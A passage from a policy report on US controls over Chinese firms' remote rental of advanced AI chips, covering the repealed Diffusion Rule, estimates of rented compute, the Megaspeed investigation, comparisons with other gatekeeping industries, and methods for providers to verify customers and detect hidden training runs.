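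In a country in the middle group, for example, a university could have bought 1,500 H100s without a license, and its order wouldn't have counted toward the country's limit. If a local cloud company then bought 30,000 under an ordinary license, only 20,000 would have remained for everyone else. If a second cloud company wanted 25,000, BIS would normally have refused the 5,000 over the limit, even if all the company's customers were hospitals. But an American cloud company with a million chips and universal approval could have installed 70,000 there, because the country's limit didn't apply to it.

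Lennart Heim, by then at the research organization RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that approved companies would have to account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections. A company could also estimate a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip answered signals from computers in known places. These measures would have given the government some control over chips after export, which Heim and Egan had described in 2023 as almost impossible.

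However, Heim also pointed out that the rule did not deal with Chinese companies using chips remotely. Its detailed provisions for countries and companies limited how many chips a Swiss company could buy but did not restrict most rentals to ByteDance, the kind of customer that most worried the government.

The rule also offended friendly governments. It put some European Union members in the favored group and others in the middle one, although they share a single market. A European official named Regnier described EU countries as "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist". Goujon and colleagues warned that fixed limits on chip numbers could soon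 become obsolete as the technology changed.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, just before companies had to start complying. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. In 2026 the Commerce Department denied reports that it planned to bring the rule back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. BIS formally repealed the rule in November, as part of the rule on remote access.

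BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced smuggling. Its fate shows that allies will object to limits on their own purchases even when the target is China. A limit on the total compute that Chinese companies can rent worldwide would avoid that problem. It would also address the worry about interchangeable chips, because it would apply regardless of what each rental was for.

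### Lost sales and Chinese chips

China was a large market before the United States closed most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are meant to protect.

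Other buyers may take the chips that Chinese companies can't buy, but they need buildings and power to run them. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that Nvidia couldn't simply redirect its sales to the West because there weren't enough data centers there. A context-sensitive rule would preserve more sales to Chinese companies than broad denial, but providers would have to pay for more checks.

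Opponents of denial also fear that it will help China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia chips will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on making better ones. Goujon and colleagues think that American officials had already accepted this risk by early 2025, betting that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, couldn't make enough of them. SMIC had reportedly doubled the share of usable chips on its AI production line to 40 percent, but it still lacked the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

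Beijing's own decisions weaken the argument that American chip denial drives Chinese self-reliance. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. Tan writes that the government has also pressed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and shown little enthusiasm for the offer of H200s. Beijing apparently wants a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia is willing to sell. American denial probably still speeds up the shift to domestic chips, because it stops Chinese companies that would rather use Nvidia's chips from buying them.

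Both approaches require identity checks, so either could lead data center owners in other countries to switch to Chinese suppliers. Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei was investing in data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none of those centers had the hardware for AI as of February 2025. The risk is likely to grow as Chinese production increases, so a rule that works well in 2026 may work less well a few years later.

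### Retaliation

In 2025 the United States extended some export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. China responded to this and to high American tariffs with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments suspended the new export restrictions for a year, but Tan notes that China still makes 93 percent of the world's magnets and could restrict their export again.

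Retaliation of this kind can hurt companies outside the AI industry, such as carmakers, so comparing only chip sales with security benefits leaves out their losses. Broad denial seems more likely to provoke retaliation, because it affects every Chinese company and gives Beijing no reason to hope for an exception. A context-sensitive rule lets Washington start with small steps and keep harsher ones in reserve.

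But discretion over licenses can also invite retaliation. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments used to change export controls only in response to real changes in security, not as leverage in negotiations. If BIS can approve or refuse each license as it likes, Beijing may reasonably treat every refusal as a bargaining move and respond with its own. Published licensing criteria would reduce that risk but leave American negotiators with less to offer.

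### Wrongly refused and wrongly approved

The two approaches lead to different mistakes. Suppose 105 Chinese companies want to rent compute and five of them would do serious harm with it. Broad denial, if it worked perfectly, would refuse all 105. Suppose officials applying a context-sensitive rule would refuse four of the five dangerous companies and ten of the harmless ones. Broad denial would then stop one more dangerous company and 90 more harmless ones.

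If each harmless rental were worth $20 million, denial would give up $1.8 billion in value to stop that one customer. Denial would be worthwhile only if the harm expected from that customer exceeded that amount.

Two people could agree on every fact about detection and danger and still disagree about the rule because they differ on whose benefits count. If $5 million of the $20 million is the provider's profit and the rest goes to the Chinese customer, an American official who counts only American gains would see a loss of $450 million, not $1.8 billion, and would choose denial more readily. An official who sees Chinese commercial success as a threat might count the customer's $15 million as a cost.

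The choice also depends on how well the checks work. If officials caught only one of the five dangerous companies, denial would stop the other four, and the case for it would be about four times as strong. Smuggling and shell companies weaken that case, because some of the customers denial is meant to stop would get chips anyway.

### One customer under both approaches

A Chinese online retailer might want to rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to choose which products to show its shoppers. This is more than twice the threshold in the November rule, but BIS exempts compute used only for commercial recommendations.

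A supporter of broad denial would refuse the retailer because it might be lying, or might start training a language model on the chips next year. Even if it kept its word, it might free 2,000 chips in China for other work. BIS justified its exemption on the grounds that recommendation systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That reasoning applies to the chips in Malaysia, but not to what the retailer does with the chips it already has.

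Heim and Egan's approach would let the retailer rent the chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, its 2,000 H100s would take about four years to reach the threshold for identity checks, 10^26 operations. The provider could end the rental if the pattern of use changed. If many Chinese companies were doing the same thing, the government would learn of it from the six-monthly reports.

Corvino's figures help test the worry about freed chips. He estimates that recommendation systems in China keep about 30,000 H100-equivalents busy. He assumes that chips doing this work are in use 55 percent of the time, so companies would need about 55,000 of them. He estimates that about 128,000 chips are devoted to training. Moving every recommendation system abroad could therefore increase China's training capacity by up to 43 percent, which would be serious, while moving only the single retailer's system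 would add less than 2 percent.

Both figures are probably too high. Corvino notes that much of this work runs on specialized or less powerful chips, whereas Chinese developers need their best chips for training. A retailer might also rent in Malaysia to serve shoppers in Southeast Asia, and that might not free any chips in China.

The argument for refusal is much stronger if the retailer is Alibaba. Alibaba runs one of China's largest shopping sites and also trains some of its leading language models, so it has both the chips and a reason to move them from running the site to training models. A small fashion retailer that has never trained a large model has neither. BIS's exemption treats the two alike because it depends only on what the rented chips are used for. BIS could answer much of the objection by denying the exemption to companies that train large models and limiting how much compute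 everyone else can rent under it.

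## Whether providers have granted too much access

Alibaba, ByteDance, and smaller Chinese companies and universities have rented advanced American chips located outside China. Until November 2026, providers largely decided for themselves whether to serve such customers. Those decisions are the best evidence of how providers use that freedom, although journalists have uncovered only some of them.

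### What providers have rented to Chinese customers

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents, in which public bodies describe what they want to buy. It found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Four named Amazon's cloud division as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries.

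Some of the purchases were small. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. At an assumed price of $4 an hour per H100, that would buy 7,000 hours, enough for about 10^22 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. This is one ten-thousandth of the threshold Heim and Egan proposed for identity checks, so their scheme would not have required a check on the university.

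A much larger request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each for a purpose it didn't disclose. A computing center in Hefei supplied them within about a month. Soon afterward, the US government put the university on its trade blacklist over quantum research with possible military uses. A careful provider would have asked questions about such an order. But the cloud company behind the servers remained unknown, and the chips may already have been in China, so perhaps no foreign provider had to decide whether to fill it.

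The intermediaries also make it hard to tell what Amazon decided, since it may have approved a reseller without knowing about Shenzhen University. Amazon said it complied with American law, and it changed or removed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language sites after Reuters asked about them. It had evidently been looking for Chinese customers, as had Google and Microsoft. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese firms, including AI start-ups, the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

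Later deals were far bigger:

| Customer | Chips | Location | Reported value | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Indonesia | About $100 million (servers) | 5,200 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | Japan | $1.2 billion (rental) | 34,000 |
| ByteDance | About 36,000 Blackwell chips | Malaysia | About $2.5 billion (servers) | 82,000 |

The last column assumes that every chip performs like a B200. ByteDance's cluster could then perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

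The ByteDance plan, which became public in March 2026, shows how a small provider can come to depend on one customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani, the cloud company that would own the machines, had about $100 million of hardware at the time and had been renting H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. The plan would add 25 times as much hardware, mostly to serve ByteDance. Nvidia did not object to the deal.

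More deals of this kind are planned. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected much of the computing power under construction in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who had reserved it for five to seven years. A Malaysian data center known as A201 is expected to open in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

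### How much they rent in total

Individual deals give little idea of the total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. King adds that if providers know the real figure, they do not share it with the public or, apparently, with the American government.

The upper bound is the amount of compute that providers could rent to anyone. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds left about 16 million. Leading American AI developers were using about 5 million of those, which left 11 million. King then sorted through a mixed category of Nvidia's other buyers, and about 9 million remained.

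Chinese companies could be renting all 9 million only if no other customers were renting any, so the real number is almost certainly much lower.

King based the lower bound on journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting from particular providers, and thinks the true figure is probably close to it because 9 million is far more than anyone has reported. ChinaTalk's separate estimate of about a million also suggests that the true figure is near the lower bound.

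Even so, 670,000 isn't a strict minimum, because a reported contract may cover chips that the provider has not yet installed, which would make the true figure lower. Journalists have surely also missed some deals, especially those that went through resellers, which would make it higher. The deals with INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance total about 121,000 H100-equivalents, so other deals would have to account for most of the 670,000.

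King calculates that renting could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute, which implies that China has at most 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Zakaria's estimate in ChinaTalk implies about 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, so 670,000 rented chips would add 37 percent. Either way, renting matters a good deal to Chinese developers.

Cloud providers would earn about $12 billion a year from renting out 670,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each. Zakaria argues in ChinaTalk that the government needs to see into cloud companies' operations, even if it doesn't mean to obstruct them, because it can't otherwise know how China uses this compute.

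### Lawful rentals and the question of harm

Most of these rentals broke no rule that the American government was enforcing at the time, though BIS now says some needed a license. The Carnegie Endowment described such arrangements as "not clandestine or illicit". According to TechSpot, a data center executive in Singapore called renting abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best chips and wanted to comply with the export rules.

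The deals are good evidence that providers will sell as much access as the law allows, but they aren't evidence that providers will break the law. Whether providers granted too much access depends on how much harm their customers were likely to do, and people who agree on the facts of every deal can still disagree about that.

Suppose the provider's margin and the customer's benefit from ByteDance's cluster total $1.5 billion. One critic fears a particular disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, and puts the chance that the cluster leads to one at 1 in 1,000. For that critic, the rental is a mistake only if the disaster would cost more than $1.5 trillion. Another critic thinks that any progress by Chinese AI developers weakens American security. On that view the harm is nearly certain, so the rental is a mistake if the harm exceeds about $1.5 billion.

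Members of Congress mostly reason like the second critic. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing in December 2026 that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work, and called this unacceptable. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records his remarks. If Scott is right, providers granted too much access on a huge scale, but the government made the same mistake. It said in October 2023 that it was considering limits on cloud access, and took three years to impose them.

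The first critic has much less evidence. None of the rentals to INF Tech, Tencent or ByteDance has a publicly documented link to an attack or a weapon. This is only weakly reassuring, because a military laboratory would hide such a link and a model's harmful uses may appear years after its training.

The public record also overrepresents signed deals, because journalists rarely learn when a provider quietly turns away a suspicious customer. The known deals don't show what share of doubtful customers providers refuse, and published accounts include little about what providers asked their customers. The prediction that a profit-seeking provider will make little effort to tell good rentals from bad ones therefore remains largely untested.

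### The Megaspeed case

American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unaccounted-for chips, went beyond lawful rentals and diverted Nvidia hardware to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. It won Nvidia's official approval within four days and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed's original parent was 7Road, a Chinese gaming company.

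Alibaba has documented financial ties to Megaspeed. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge was still active in November 2026, according to corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reports that two entries for Apex came to $3.64 billion, including an order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

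Those contracts look like large purchases of computing power, which could have been lawful. Reuters couldn't tell from the records who ultimately used the chips, whether anyone in China accessed them remotely, or whether any went to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments announced no charges when they published this timeline in November 2026.

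In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The newspaper later reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given permission. TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* relays another New York Times report, which TNW had not verified, that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents.

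On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on its trade blacklist. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that senators and the Treasury secretary had criticized the department for not acting sooner. A blacklisting requires much less proof than a conviction. Commerce cited a significant risk that the company was involved in diversion.

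Four days later Bloomberg reported the strongest physical evidence so far. In loan documents, two Chinese companies described Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang. The hardware included a rack of 72 chips, which Bloomberg traced by serial number to a Taiwanese manufacturer. The Straits Times, which carried the report, says the company with the rack overlaps significantly with Megaspeed and describes itself as one of its service providers. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the hardware there.

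Malaysia's trade ministry is also working with customs officers to find out whether any of Speedmatrix's AI chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Speedmatrix could import the chips freely, but since July 2025 anyone sending advanced American chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit. The article reports that the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one.

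The Megaspeed case is a better test of how Nvidia chooses customers than of how ordinary cloud providers do. Nvidia had to decide whether to keep supplying a new company with Chinese connections and billions of dollars to spend. If Megaspeed smuggled chips, it was the wrongdoer rather than a provider that screened its customers carelessly. If it only rented compute to Alibaba, it did what several other companies were doing openly.

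Nvidia's public confidence that its chips were not being diverted looks misplaced in hindsight. In May 2025, the same month investigators asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed records, chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he told a House inquiry that he had seen reports of smuggling and would not repeat his earlier denials, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

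Dan Traficonte, an expert on technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power and still missed smuggling by a determined customer. Tom's Hardware notes that selling mostly through intermediaries makes such customers harder to catch. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The Megaspeed case would be poor evidence about the profit motive, which is present in every sale, if something other than profit affected how Nvidia treated the company.

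### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

The Financial Times, citing five people, reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia had demanded that foreign cloud providers do at least 51 percent of their business outside China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia had set no such limit before and has not confirmed this one. TechRadar reports that Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers passed on the condition by word of mouth during the summer. It applies worldwide, but only to future contracts.

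The condition limits how much a provider depends on Chinese customers but doesn't distinguish among them. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese developer, while one with 1,000 chips could rent only 490 to Chinese customers, even if those customers were all hospitals. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company that is probably Chinese. An operator in that position could keep that customer only if its other business grew to about 2.3 times its present size.

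That would be hard for many providers. A Singapore cloud company complained to the Financial Times that it could not easily find enough international customers outside the United States. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026, TechRadar reports.

Did Nvidia act before the government pressed it to? The order of events suggests otherwise:

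| Date | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Officials say they are considering limits on cloud access | |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce asks for Nvidia's Megaspeed records, then inspects Megaspeed | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| January 2026 | The House votes to let BIS regulate remote access | |
| March 2026 | | Nvidia doesn't object to ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia |
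| Summer 2026 | | Nvidia reportedly introduces the 51 percent condition |
| November 2026 | Officials express concern about Tencent's lease; BIS announces its rule on 16 November | Oracle cancels the lease; chip sellers reportedly refuse neoclouds with any Chinese customers |

Nvidia deserves some credit for introducing the condition several months before any rule required it. But by then officials had discussed limits for more than two years, the House had voted for them by a huge majority, and investigators had examined Nvidia's sales records. Prosecutors had also charged employees of the server builder Supermicro with smuggling. Nvidia had good reason to expect a rule and to want a record of restraint when it came.

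Other companies also acted after outsiders noticed a customer. Amazon changed its Chinese promotions after reporters called, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 after the Guardian's investigation, and Oracle dropped Tencent after officials objected. These cases fit the view that reputation and the threat of regulation influence providers only when someone is watching, but they don't rule out that companies also restrain themselves in private.

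Companies can also influence the rules they follow. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had successfully lobbied to keep new limits on chip sales to China out of the previous year's defense bill. If so, "we sell what the law allows" is a weaker defense for Nvidia than for a small neocloud that didn't help shape the law. Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to "comply fully". He also listed new precautions, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and technology to detect smuggled chips, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

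### Criminals in the cloud

Criminals rent from cloud providers too, though mostly for ordinary web hosting. In January 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull, which hosted websites for investment scams, had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull that May and linked it to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims.

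Amazon replied that Funnull had obtained the accounts by fraud and never paid for them, so Amazon lost money. If that is right, profit can't explain why Amazon served this customer. Providers have a financial reason to remove people who use stolen cards, and the more likely problem is that they can't recognize them quickly enough. Profit may still have contributed indirectly, because quick, automatic sign-up attracts honest customers but also lets in some dishonest ones.

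There is less evidence about the small firms that rent out single AI chips by the hour. Their customers could use a few chips to run a model that writes scam messages or malicious code, but not to train a leading model. Weak identity checks at such a firm would therefore be evidence that criminals could misuse its chips, but little evidence that a military laboratory could rent 10,000 chips unnoticed.

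### What happened at banks, drug wholesalers and pollution auditors

The law has long required businesses in some other industries to act as gatekeepers, and courts or researchers have assessed how well they did so. These cases are useful comparisons because those businesses had a clear duty, while most compute providers had none.

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper program against money laundering. It agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

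TD Bank can't have earned much from the criminals, because their money was a tiny share of its business. Instead, it saved money on checks, as executives held the compliance budget roughly flat from year to year while the bank and its risks grew. In the ByteDance deal, the incentive that could lead to harm is the large profit from a single customer. A large cloud company with thousands of mid-sized customers may resemble TD Bank more closely, and would be tempted to save on checks for all of them.

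Compute providers face a different detection problem from banks. Banks handle millions of payments, but investigators know what laundering looks like because people have laundered money in similar ways for decades. A compute provider has perhaps a few dozen customers large enough to train an advanced model, so it can examine each one, but it has few past offenders to compare them with. TD Bank was also breaking a rule that regulators had already written, so its failure is an argument for enforcing rules strictly, not just writing them.

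Drug wholesalers look more like compute providers. They deliver a useful product in bulk and know how much each customer orders, but not what happens to it afterward. Since the 1970s, federal rules have required them to report suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart from the customer's normal pattern. McKesson, one of the three largest wholesalers, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013. According to the Justice Department, it reported 16 of them as suspicious, or about one in 100,000.

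McKesson paid more than $13 million in 2008 to settle claims that it failed to report suspicious orders. That penalty evidently did not change its behavior enough, because it paid another $150 million in 2017.

A drug wholesaler can spot a small-town pharmacy that orders millions of pills by comparing it with thousands of other pharmacies and with the number of people who live nearby. Unusual orders are harder for compute providers to spot, because AI developers differ so much from one another, and their needs grow so fast, that a tenfold jump in an order may be normal. Compute providers do have the advantage that they can cut off a customer partway through its use of the computing power, whereas a wholesaler can't take back pills it has already supplied.

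The best evidence that payment distorts a gatekeeper's judgment comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams remeasured some of the smokestacks to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

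Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by polluting less, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

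The trial is unusually good evidence because factories got the new system by chance, so differences between the groups of factories can't easily explain the result. It doesn't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced several together. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally removed their reason to please the client, and repeat measurements made lying riskier. A government that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

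Nobody could apply the whole design to compute, because an auditor sells only a report, which someone else can pay for, while a cloud company depends on rent from its customers. A government could instead assign outside auditors at random to check providers' customer records, and pay them from a fund to which all providers contribute. Those auditors could verify who owns a customer and count its chips, much as the teams in Gujarat remeasured smoke. Verifying what the customer was using the chips for would be harder, because no instrument measures that.

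## Whether providers can check customers and their use of compute

An access rule can work only if someone can check the facts it depends on. Compute providers can enforce a limit on large customers because they can easily count the chips each customer uses. A ban on military work would be harder to enforce, since providers can rarely tell military work from other uses.

| Question | What the provider sees | What it has to infer | What stays hidden |
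|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company papers, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Whether the company is a genuine business | Who is behind a front company with real papers |
| Who owns it? | Listed shareholders and whatever the customer declares | Who controls the company | Private agreements and undisclosed investors |
| How much compute does it use? | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | How many operations the chips performed | Compute the customer rents elsewhere |
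| Is it training or running a model? | Power use and network traffic, sometimes how busy each chip is | The type of work | Some well-disguised training |
| What is the model for? | The customer's own explanation | Whether the explanation fits the size of the job | Code, data and intentions |

### Who the customer is

Heim and colleagues found that providers already record names, billing addresses, payment cards, login times and the language of a customer's devices. A customer can fake much of this, but the records still help a provider notice when one customer is posing as several. Egan and Heim expected most providers to look for this already, because people open extra accounts to get around ordinary terms of service.

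Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check the few customers that want thousands of chips the way banks check risky clients. Banks examine these clients more closely and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them and their owners. A company of this size gives up little privacy by handing over its registration papers and its directors' names.

Genuine documents can show that a customer is a real company, but not what will happen to its chips. Megaspeed was a real company, yet investigators later had to ask who used its chips and where the chips went.

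### Who owns it

In 2025, the United States briefly extended its blacklist to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that the shares of several listed firms counted together, including shares they held through other companies. If one listed firm owned 30 percent of a customer and another owned 25 percent, the rule covered the customer. Foley Hoag concluded that exporters had to trace ownership all the way to the top to comply.

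The November 2026 rule instead uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, but the required customer checks also cover control, which is harder to establish. A minority shareholder may control a company through special voting rights, and a lender or a dominant customer may have as much influence as an owner. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged assets to a company that Alibaba owns, which a list of shareholders doesn't show. National Law Review reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included control to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

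A regulator can enforce an ownership rule even when ownership is unclear, by making customers prove who owns them before they get any chips. Under the 2025 rule, for example, an exporter that couldn't establish who owned a customer had to apply for a license. The burden falls hardest on honest companies whose investors expect confidentiality, or whose home countries keep poor company records.

### How much compute it uses

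Billing records are the provider's most reliable evidence. They list the chips a customer rented and the hours it had them, and Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Using them does not further reduce the customer's privacy.

To estimate training compute from chip-hours, the provider has to guess what share of peak speed the chips achieved, and it may not know whether the customer used 16-bit numbers or the faster 8-bit ones.

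Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Plausible assumptions give a wide range below and slightly above that:

| Share of peak speed | Number format | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent | 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 55 percent | 16-bit | 4.3 × 10^25 |
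| 55 percent | 8-bit | 8.6 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, but all of them are below 10^26, so the provider can be fairly confident that the customer didn't reach the 2023 reporting threshold on these machines. On the same assumptions, the provider would be unsure only about customers that rent between roughly 12,000 and 51,000 H100s for 90 days. A regulator could require closer measurement for only those customers.

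These estimates are also upper limits for any single model, because the customer may have trained ten small models instead of one large one. All four estimates exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but the customer may not have trained any single model above that threshold.

Chips keep a running count of the instructions they carry out, so a provider that can read those counts doesn't have to guess how busy the chips were. Power use gives a rougher estimate because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

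A regulator would also have to say which assumptions providers should use, because otherwise two honest providers could report very different figures for the same customer. Heim and colleagues calculated that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s running at 34 percent of peak. With the peak speed used here, about 38,000 running at the same percentage would be enough.

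BIS avoids this problem by counting chips instead of operations. It also has a second test, which an operator can apply using its own billing records. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's compute. A data center that rents 300 of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company is far below the threshold of 758, but it would still need a license under the 2023 rule if BIS's reading is right.

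### Whether it is training or running a model

Training uses the hardware differently from running a finished model, so a provider can often tell the two apart without reading the customer's code. In training, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then update those numbers. Calculating the changes takes about twice as much computing as processing the examples, and running a finished model involves neither calculating changes nor making updates. During training on a large cluster, the chips also exchange results before starting the next batch, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second.

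Early tests of this idea took place under easy conditions. Heim and colleagues describe software that learned from records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT and could tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on few types of machine. They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

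Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could detect training that someone was trying to hide. Every second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then taught their software to recognize them.

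Other researchers measured electricity from outside the chip, so an operator can't falsify the readings through software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar sensor but gave the detection software examples of only the permitted work, none of AI training, and it flagged anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a single meter on a whole data center's power supply would be enough to detect training.

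| Study | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent accuracy | Caught 43 to 87 percent when the person hiding training had studied the software |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent accuracy on models the software had not seen | Caught 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of recordings of forbidden training | The same, across five disguises |
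| Kimpson and colleagues | Caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of data | Caught at least 87 percent of training runs over a full day |

These are good results, but none of the four studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight at once. Kimpson also used one chip, with a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Training may be easier to recognize on more chips because the chips have to exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips.

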